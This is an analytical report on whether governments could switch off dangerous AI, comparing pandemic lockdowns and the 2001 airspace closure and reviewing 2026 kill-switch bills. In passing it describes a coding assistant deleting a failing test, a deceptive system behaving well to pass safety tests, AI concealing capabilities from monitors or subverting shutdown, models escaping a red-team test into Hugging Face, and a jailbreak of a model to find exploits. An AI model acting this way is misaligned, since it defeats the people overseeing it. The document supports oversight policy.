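Some people became more hopeful about AI because governments imposed lockdowns that had seemed impossible. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in a 2020 discussion under his post *AGIs as collectives* that he had not been sure lockdowns were "a tool in the arsenal of democracies". He had also expected food shortages, which never came. Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, replied that large numbers of people were still dying needlessly. Dai argued that if society responds to every danger but does it badly, all risks shrink by roughly the same proportion, so the risk that most needed work beforehand still needs it most. This is a good reason to keep working on AI safety, but it doesn't contradict Ngo, who had said only that democracies could do more than he thought.

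A LessWrong post from June 2020, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, generalised from the kind of surprise Ngo expressed. (X-risks, or existential risks, could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.) The post collected forecasts from early in the pandemic and found that many had underestimated how forcefully people would respond. One forum member had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough for it to work. The post concluded that people and governments plan badly but react strongly once a danger is close, and that their reaction fades as the danger recedes.

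The reaction also has a maximum strength. People stayed in when cases rose and went out when cases fell, which kept the epidemic from exploding in most places. But according to the post, this would have failed against a virus so contagious that each infected person infected eight others. The post's scenario for AI is a couple of years of ignored warnings and small disasters, then a sudden rush of bans either just before the crisis or just too late.

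One commenter replied that people had reacted so strongly only because isolating was also in their own interest. The spending data from the United States and Denmark support that reply. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because a firm that switches off its AI alone gets little protection.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett expected people to regulate AI well before a disaster, without needing a last-minute panic. He reasoned that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI would improve noticeably over years, and that people naturally care about not being killed by it. By then President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had organised an international summit, and many leading AI scientists had signed a warning about extinction, all before AI had done much harm or had much effect on the economy. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035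 the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception by the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulations. He was more worried that governments would rush into badly designed rules.

Attention has not grown as steadily as this suggests. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and an article that year in Just Security, a law and policy journal, mentioned reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. Barnett was also predicting regulation, and requiring companies to test their models is far less disruptive than ordering them to switch those models off.

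### The lesson of Three Mile Island

The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* bases its prediction on the history of nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody could show that the accident had killed anyone, but according to the post, the accident led to rules so strict that new American plants no longer made financial sense.

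The post argues that governments did less about pandemics after COVID-19 because a pandemic is a natural event with nobody obvious to punish, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it. In the comments, its author imagines a large technology firm releasing an AI agent that people install in infrastructure and military equipment. Groups of these agents then turn on humans and kill many of them in public. Politicians would compete to condemn the firm, the firm would close its AI research, and Congress would create a regulator like the one for medicines.

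AI executives seem to find something like this believable. Tangermann's *Blast Radius* describes reporting by The Economist that industry leaders fear a "Chernobyl-style event" that would turn the public against their technology.

But Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent for a shutdown than for a ban on building more. American power companies had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, so the accident was not the only cause of the decline in new reactors. Most existing reactors kept running, and the undamaged one at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and supplied electricity until 2019. People turned against new plants but kept using the old ones, which roughly fits the worry that a technology is hard to switch off once society depends on it.

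Commenters on the post raised other doubts:

- **The public may never agree on the cause.** Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, others blame terrorists or an accident, and by the time the evidence points to an AI, the disaster is old news and nobody knows which AI it was.
- **The rules may miss the most dangerous projects.** Nuclear regulation hardly touched nuclear weapons. By analogy, a government might ban the public from buying the chips that run AI but let major laboratories carry on.
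- **The first disasters may be too small.** Weaker systems are more likely to cause small disasters than large ones, and a small one might not provoke strong rules.
- **Other developers may take over.** A crackdown could stop the most advanced projects and leave the field to secret or foreign ones that are less careful.

Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought the post's title was too confident. He thought a warning shot could plausibly either delay dangerous AI or hasten it. He was more confident that a single shock would not make a civilisation that was badly mishandling AI handle it reasonably well, unless it was already close to doing so. The post's author agreed with this last point, and doubted that the imagined disaster would happen, since an AI able to kill so many people could probably kill everyone.

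In a separate forum discussion, one participant estimated the reaction if AI caused at least a million sudden, graphic deaths in or near the rich world and everyone clearly blamed the AI. He gave a better than 75 percent chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI activity would stop for a month, and a better than 50 percent chance that it would stop for a year. He said he lacked the information to give meaningful probabilities, but his guess shows how much even an optimist's forecast can depend on agreement about the cause.

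### A room filling with smoke

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument against waiting for a clear signal. It starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Only 10 percent of students responded when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

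Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people staying calm. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, only signs that people will always be able to dispute.

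He also argues that experts can be very close to a breakthrough without knowing it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Grace (2021) replied that even fire alarms don't work like this. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm also rang, but the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. Grace thinks people usually escape dangers more slowly. As evidence builds up, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking out early, and each of them makes it easier for the next. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace admits it may still be too slow for AI.

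The two shutdowns fit different sides of this dispute. In September 2001, the second crash at the World Trade Center did much of what Yudkowsky wants from an alarm, because millions of people saw it and nobody could still think the first had been an accident. In early 2020, concern grew gradually over weeks, and once Italy had locked down, other European governments probably found it less embarrassing to follow. This is close to Grace's account, and it shows that a society can shut down without an alarm, though only after losing valuable time.

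People can also decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown, as Europe had with its standing rule on volcanic ash. A government could do the same for AI by specifying which behaviour would trigger a halt. Someone would still have to decide whether the behaviour had occurred, but officials would have less to fear from calling for a halt first.

### Warnings people had and did not use

A slow AI takeoff should be safer than a fast one because it gives people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warnings and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, argued that the world had the same advantages before COVID-19 and wasted most of them.

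Governments had learned some lessons from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, but those lessons did not cover a virus like COVID-19 that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or tests. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where sceptics also tend to seem prudent and people who call for early action tend to seem panicked.

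Barnett objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus was unknown until shortly before it spread everywhere, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would be doing much of the world's work before the dangerous period began. He expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars. The effects of COVID-19 were harder to see, because it took months of data analysis to show that the disease was worse than seasonal flu, and it killed mostly old people.

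Another commenter answered that the world had received many earlier warnings, including swine flu, bird flu and Ebola. Krakovna partly accepted Barnett's objection, saying that the scramble of 2020 was most like a takeoff lasting months, but that the lack of preparation in the years before it was relevant to a slow takeoff. Krakovna also doubted that familiarity with AI would make people fear it. If every home had a robot, Krakovna argued, some owners would worry more, but others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

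Barnett is probably right that AI itself will be hard to miss. But people can notice a technology and still miss its dangers, or recognize the dangers and accept them. Cars are a difficult example for his argument, because deaths from car crashes are well known and have never led to a general shutdown of driving.

The timing supports his side better. Another participant in the debate noted that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a takeoff lasting several years. The same participant warned that a slow takeoff might never bring a crisis that forces a decision, so people might spend the extra years putting it off.

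Later waves of the pandemic gave mixed evidence about whether governments learn. Krakovna added afterwards that Britain had delayed its response to the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and that several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. But Krakovna thought governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus, and took this as a reason to hope that small AI disasters could train institutions to handle larger ones.

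The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, presents a less hopeful view of this kind of learning. Its main example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but one might have expected even a small chance that it did to end the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do such work, so stopping it would have caused little disruption. As of August 2025, the research continued in much of the world with few restrictions.

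This tests the argument better than lockdowns do, because it concerns the suspected source of the danger and not just its spread. It shows that having little to lose from switching something off is not enough to make it happen. Without agreement about what caused the pandemic, nobody had a strong enough reason to act, and the dispute over the virus's origin became political.

The website also compares AI disasters with the fire that killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. A warning shot might therefore persuade people to halt AI without their knowing how to restart it safely.

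Shocks can also bring a strong reaction against the wrong target. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to do so and used the attacks as an opportunity. According to the website, an AI disaster would probably lead to a halt only if people in government already wanted one and had a plan ready.

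### The airspace closure, lockdowns and an AI halt compared

| | US airspace, 2001 | Lockdowns, 2020 | A halt to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Live on television | Weeks of rising deaths, mostly in hospitals and care homes | Could be dramatic, slight or invisible |
| Certainty about the cause | High within an hour | High for the virus, low for its origin | Probably disputed |
| Duration | Two days for airlines, longer for private flying | Weeks or months, often repeated | Until someone can show the system is safe |
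| Reversibility | High | High for most businesses, low for lost schooling | High for the computers, lower for lost markets |
| Substitutes | Cars, trains, telephones | Remote work, deliveries | Older software and people who still know the work |
| Who pays | Airlines, their workers, then taxpayers | Workers, small firms, children, then taxpayers | AI companies, investors and everyone who relies on AI |
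| Gains to rivals who carry on | Small, since all airlines stopped | Small, since most countries closed | Possibly very large |
| Can the threat hide or persuade? | Hijackers hid until they struck | A virus can spread unseen but can't argue | Possibly both |

In 2001 and 2020 the danger was separate from the activity that people stopped. Airports could search passengers for weapons, restaurants could wait for the virus to recede, and afterwards the planes and restaurants were as useful as before. A misaligned AI system is itself both useful and dangerous. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post that looks back on the whole pandemic, predicts that people will go on living with AI even if it has killed millions, because AI also brings benefits, whereas COVID-19 was almost purely a threat.

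That also makes it harder to say when a halt should end. Regulators would need a test of whether a system was safe, comparable to the airport security reviews of 2001 or the ash limit of 2010. A deceptive system might behave well to pass the test. If nobody trusted the test, the halt could last far longer than the four to 16 weeks that most people in the British poll were willing to support.

A shutdown does less lasting harm to computers and stored models than a school closure does to pupils, and an operator who switched off a harmless AI system could restart it within hours. But nobody can recall a dangerous system after copies have spread. This favours halting briefly on weak evidence, as air traffic managers did in 2001, provided that a mistaken halt doesn't discredit the next one. Even a brief halt could cause permanent losses, for instance if patients missed urgent treatment or customers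 moved to a foreign supplier.

Competition between countries may be the largest difference between these precedents and an AI shutdown. The 2001 order grounded every American airline at once, so none lost business to a competitor that kept flying. A country that halted AI alone could lose money and military advantage to one that did not. Just Security warns that even a single AI disaster could undermine public trust and slow innovation, leaving the United States behind its competitors. Officials who share this concern would hesitate to slow innovation deliberately by ordering a halt.

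Like hijackers and viruses, an AI system can go unnoticed for a while, as OpenAI's escaped models apparently did in 2026. Unlike a virus, it might also weaken the decision to halt it by telling people that the reports about it are false. In the forum debates, several people feared that AI would become a party-political issue and that a dangerous system would easily find people to defend it. It might not need to persuade many, because people who depend on a system already have reasons to believe it is harmless.

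A halt to AI would have some advantages over these earlier shutdowns. It would not confine anyone at home, and the public would have a company to blame. The largest AI systems run in far fewer places than there are shops and schools. These advantages would matter most early on, before people depended heavily on AI and before copies had spread.

### How much a halt would be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the pandemic to estimate what people should be willing to give up to make AI safer. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

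The US government values an average life at about $10 million when it decides on safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's output per person in a year, about $85,000. Jones multiplies three quantities to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Deliberately low figures of 0.01, 1 percent and 180 give 1.8 percent of income. In Jones's full model the baseline is 15.8 percent a year for ten years, but it can fall to zero if the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model and finds that even at a risk of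 about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove it.

These are estimates of what people should be willing to pay, and people often pay much less. Jones cites an earlier paper that put society's willingness to pay to avoid the pandemic at 28 percent of a year's output, seven times the 4 percent loss that Americans accepted. Lockdowns could not have prevented every death, so the gap is not simply a failure of will. The 4 percent also includes losses from customers who stayed home to protect themselves. Both models concern paying for safety while AI carries on, so they leave out the benefits that people would lose in a halt, which could be large. In earlier work, Jones found that it can be worth accepting quite a high risk of disaster if AI both speeds up growth and helps people live longer.

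### A window that opens and closes

The earlier inequality, *p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, can show how the timing might work if *e* now stands for the chance that a halt works. The rule is only an illustration, and every number below is invented.

Suppose a disaster would cost a country $1,000 billion (*H*), and a halt in year 0 would cost $10 billion. Over ten years, as the evidence becomes clearer, the perceived probability of disaster, *p*, rises from 0.5 percent to 40 percent. Meanwhile the country becomes more dependent on AI, so the cost of halting doubles every two years. Copies of the system also spread, which makes a halt less likely to work.

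| Year | Perceived probability (*p*) | Chance a halt works (*e*) | Expected loss avoided | Cost of halting (*C*) | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | No |
| 2 | 3% | 90% | $27 billion | $20 billion | Yes |
| 4 | 8% | 80% | $64 billion | $40 billion | Yes |
| 6 | 15% | 60% | $90 billion | $80 billion | Yes |
| 8 | 25% | 40% | $100 billion | $160 billion | No |
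| 10 | 40% | 20% | $80 billion | $320 billion | No |

In year 0 people are too unsure of the danger to halt the system. A halt looks worthwhile by year 2 and still does in year 6, but no longer does by year 8. In year 10 people are 80 times as sure of the danger as they were at the start, but a halt would cause four times as much loss as they could expect it to prevent.

Small changes to the example shift the window a lot. If people noticed the danger four years later and nothing else changed, the window would never open. In year 6, for example, they would see only a 3 percent risk, and a halt would cost $80 billion to avoid an expected loss of $18 billion. If the country instead kept enough trained staff and backup systems to hold the cost of halting at $60 billion or less, a halt would still be worthwhile in year 10. It would also be worthwhile then if the country kept the chance of a successful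 halt at 90 percent, even if the cost rose to $320 billion. Dependence therefore closes the window in this example only because the halt also becomes less likely to work.

Raising *H* changes the answer more than anything else. Someone who thinks the disaster could kill everyone would set *H* far above $1,000 billion, and for them the window is already open in year 0. People with the same evidence and the same estimate of *p* can therefore disagree completely about whether to halt. The rule also assumes that people choose only once, but in practice they could halt for a month, learn something and decide again.

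Competition can close the window even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose three countries run equally dangerous systems, and a disaster caused by any of them would harm all three. A country that halts alone removes only a third of the danger but pays the full cost of halting. In year 4 it would spend $40 billion to avoid an expected loss of about $21 billion, and it would do no better in any other year in the table. If all three halted together in year 4, each would avoid an expected loss of $64 billion for the same $40 billion.

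## Legal powers and crisis exercises for switching AI off

Air traffic managers in 2001 issued ground stops every day, and most governments in 2020 had public health laws written for epidemics. Nobody has comparable experience of halting AI. American officials can restrict AI companies, and did so in June 2026, but no agency has the everyday job of stopping AI systems the way the FAA's Command Center stops flights.

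### What American officials can do now

In a paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues focus on moderate dangers from AI. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. If the system were only moderately dangerous, people would expect officials to follow the law, which offers no quick way to cut off its electricity.

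In the example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The developer can't switch the agent off because its licence controls only what the firm may build and sell. The government therefore has to persuade or compel the firm or the data centre's operator to shut it down.

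If neither acts voluntarily, the government's realistic option is to go to court. In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. But government lawyers still have to identify a defendant, draft the papers and produce facts showing that the harm is immediate. Though fast for a lawsuit, this would take longer than the 2001 decision to land every plane, which came about three minutes after news that the Pentagon had been hit.

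Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. They put it last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first two columns of the table below follow their ladder, and the third lists what else each response would probably stop.

| Response | Who can act | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using it | Nothing |
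| Disconnect it and revoke its access to accounts | Developer or cloud provider | Work that relies on the same accounts |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Every customer's use of that model |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | Other tenants' systems |
| Compel networks to disconnect the site | Network companies, internet exchanges, data centre operator | Other tenants' connections |
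| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Anything else on the same supply |

The government appears only in the last row, where it has no quick legal power. For every row above it, the government depends on private companies or a judge.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the person with technical control of a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. It also warns that a broader intervention may do more collateral damage. Disconnecting a whole data centre, for example, affects far more people than disconnecting one chip.

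Officials are also more willing to act when the available switches are narrow. An official who can suspend a single customer's account needs only modest evidence, because a mistake would inconvenience only that customer. If the only choices are to do nothing or to close a data centre that hospitals use, the same official has to be much surer of the danger. In the earlier inequality, narrower switches lower *C*.

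Whoever gives an order must first know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Someone must then check that it worked. In 2001 the Command Center barely had to ask these questions, because controllers could speak to nearly every pilot and see on radar whether the planes were descending.

Even a lawful and well-aimed order might not be enough to switch off a powerful AI system, since such systems run across many computers and, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, cannot be shut off from a single point.

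Companies are developing some of the missing shutdown procedures themselves. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI overhauled its response system, and Axios reports that it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would work somewhat like Europe's standing rule on volcanic ash. Refineries and chemical plants have used standardised emergency shutdown systems of this kind for years. But OpenAI's procedures would cover only systems it runs, and OpenAI would decide which issues count as severe.

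### A shutdown under export law

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch them off in June. Anthropic attributed the controls to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them.

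The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

The June order is the best evidence that the American government can already stop a commercial AI model quickly. It doesn't contradict Colgan and colleagues, because it went to a single company that controlled access to both models and was willing to comply. Nobody had to find a runaway system or argue over who was responsible for it. The same order would have been much less useful in their example, where the developer has no way to switch the system off.

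The episode also shows a risk of using a power for something it wasn't designed to do. Officials restricted access for foreigners, but the result was a complete shutdown that cut off American customers too.

Franklin Roosevelt also used a power meant for another purpose when he closed the banks in 1933, and Congress approved the closure within days. A president facing an obvious AI emergency might do the same. The lack of a law written for shutting down AI is therefore probably a bigger obstacle in a moderate emergency than in a catastrophic one. That is a serious weakness if moderate emergencies come first, because they would be the easiest to stop.

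### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its main provisions would require companies to keep the ability to shut their AI systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days and update them every year.

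The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
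- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could suspend particular accounts, end all access or shut the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify the company's compliance.

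A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Halting first and arguing afterwards resembles what happened in 2001, and it suits a danger that moves quickly, as long as the halt is easy to reverse.

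Breaking the bill's general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year, so a company whose system earned more than that would still earn more than it paid in fines. The Secretary could impose a fine only after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. If a company refused to comply, the faster remedy would be a lawsuit by the Attorney General, which would again depend on the courts.

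### What the bill would miss

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which seems too slow for an emergency power. OpenAI apparently took about a week to learn what its models had done in July. A company that was equally slow to notice, and then used its full 15 days, could lawfully tell the government about three weeks after the event, when a shutdown order might be pointless.

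The bill also exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident most often cited in its favour. CISA could argue that the exemption ended when the models left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers would argue that the exemption still applied.

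The sponsors may not have had that incident in mind when they wrote the exemption, since the draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. They could still amend the draft to close the gap. Without an amendment, the exemption would cover the period when a new model is least understood.

The example from Colgan and colleagues would probably fall outside the bill too. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from an AI agent, and the bill does not cover the data centre that houses the agent. The developer might be large enough to be covered, but it could not comply with an order to shut down the agent.

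The bill takes dependence on AI into account by requiring CISA to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to have milder measures ready, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. If companies kept such backups ready, a shutdown would be less disruptive. That requirement may be more useful than the emergency power, although CISA would only have to consider imposing it.

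In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position, because Democrats will control the House and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

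### Other American proposals

A narrower bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, has already failed once. It would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

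Paul argued that AI would spread through the whole economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's question is a fair criticism of a loosely drafted bill. But the spread he predicted is a reason to act sooner, because a switch gets harder to fit as more hospitals rely on software without one.

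Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a much more far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or have dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, which dates the bill to 3 September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill was publicly launched on 23 September and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry.

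Like a ground stop, the pause would mostly leave present systems running. The ban on deploying systems that can subvert a shutdown command could reach further, because if regulators found that a model already in wide use could do this, someone would presumably have to switch it off.

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417, a House bill from the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean and an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among recent moves to require AI kill switches. Newsom issued the order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. A governor's order ordinarily directs state agencies and can't by itself impose new duties on companies, so this one doesn't yet create a power to shut AI down. California matters more than most states because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there.

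Congress could also limit how states regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, but no bill text has followed. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject any federal standard that prevented states from setting stricter rules.

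A lack of public concern doesn't seem to be holding these bills back. September polling cited by Frazier found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. That same month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect the Kennedy bill, the Sanders bill or a safety bill from Josh Hawley to advance.

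### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Brendan Steinhauser, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act and heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Lieu argues that the government also needs clear authority and a process for shutting models down. Moran argues that the bill is compatible with progress because people can keep developing AI as long as they can still control it.

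Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object in the legal journal Lawfare that it remains unclear who would shut down what, and when. This is true across all the proposals. Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, Lieu and Moran would give it to a Cabinet secretary, and Sanders and Casar would create a new department.

The objection is weaker against the Lieu and Moran bill taken alone, which names the person who decides and lists the available measures. The bill is vague mainly about evidence, because it requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred but sets no standard of proof. The unintended-goal trigger is also very broad. The Secretary might be able to apply it to a coding assistant that deleted a failing test to make a program appear to work.

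Researchers define "loss of control" much more narrowly. The think tank RAND reserves the term for failures of human oversight that lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, and Colgan and colleagues adopt its wording. Under the bill, a Secretary could declare a loss of control even when no catastrophe was expected. A broad trigger lets officials act before anyone dies. It also lets an unscrupulous administration punish a company it dislikes, and the company would have to stay offline while it appealed. The main protections against this are the proportionality requirement and the report to Congress.

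Some opponents think the switch itself is the danger, a position stated in the title of a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They have a point, because an attacker could try to trigger a mechanism that halts a system used by hospitals and power companies, or an official could trigger it by mistake. But large developers can already switch off the models they host, as Anthropic did in June, so a legal duty to maintain and secure that ability would add less new danger than the title implies.

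Colgan and colleagues object instead that proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This seems to be the more serious problem, because Congress can name a responsible official in one sentence, but working out whom that official should contact in an emergency takes an organisation. The FAA had spent decades building one before it needed to clear US airspace on 9/11.

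### Britain declines a last-resort power

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The proposal was for a "last-resort power" that officials would not use routinely. The government rejected it on 11 September, when the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

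The UK government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if people could still get or develop the same systems elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Any country that halts AI alone faces the same difficulty.

The government's reasoning fits an AI that attacks Britain from a foreign server, but it doesn't justify having no shutdown power at all. A dangerous system might be running in a British data centre, or British hospitals might be using a model that had begun to give harmful advice. Switching off either one in Britain would protect people there, whatever happened abroad. Similarly, when volcanic ash drifted over Europe in 2010, each country could protect the planes in its own airspace without waiting for the others.

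Kelly's article raises another difficulty for Britain, its reliance on foreign technology. The June suspension applied to every user of Anthropic's two models, so anyone in Britain who relied on them lost access because of a decision in Washington. A country that imports most of its AI may have less control than it wants over whether a system is switched off or kept on.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British regulation, alongside powers to examine models and compulsory reporting of incidents. The committee, which includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, argues that growth depends on safety because AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

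On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan to seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. This is consistent with the refusal in September, because an agreement among the largest economies would address the objection that a halt by Britain alone would achieve little. It would not address the committee's point, because even if other countries agreed to halt a particular system, Britain would still need a law allowing somebody to order the British part of the halt.

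### Rehearsing the decision

Governments run simulated crises partly to find out which powers and plans they lack. RAND did this for AI in *Infinite Potential* (2025), a set of exercises in which participants played senior American national security officials advising the president. In one scenario, the "Robot Insurgency", cyberattacks had killed people and disrupted essential services. The participants did not know at first whether a foreign government, some other group or an AI acting on its own was responsible.

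Much of their discussion was about that question, because the answer changed what they could sensibly do. They could threaten or retaliate against a hostile government, but they had far fewer ready options against an AI that nobody was directing, and they might need help from the foreign governments they had just suspected. RAND concluded that the United States needs faster technical analysis of such attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and response plans and lines of communication arranged in advance.

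The players' hesitation shows a risk in relying on the precedent of 2001, when the nature of the attack was plain within the hour. After an AI incident, officials might spend the most important hours working out what they were dealing with. Colgan and colleagues likewise list failure to agree quickly that control has been lost as one reason milder responses might fail.

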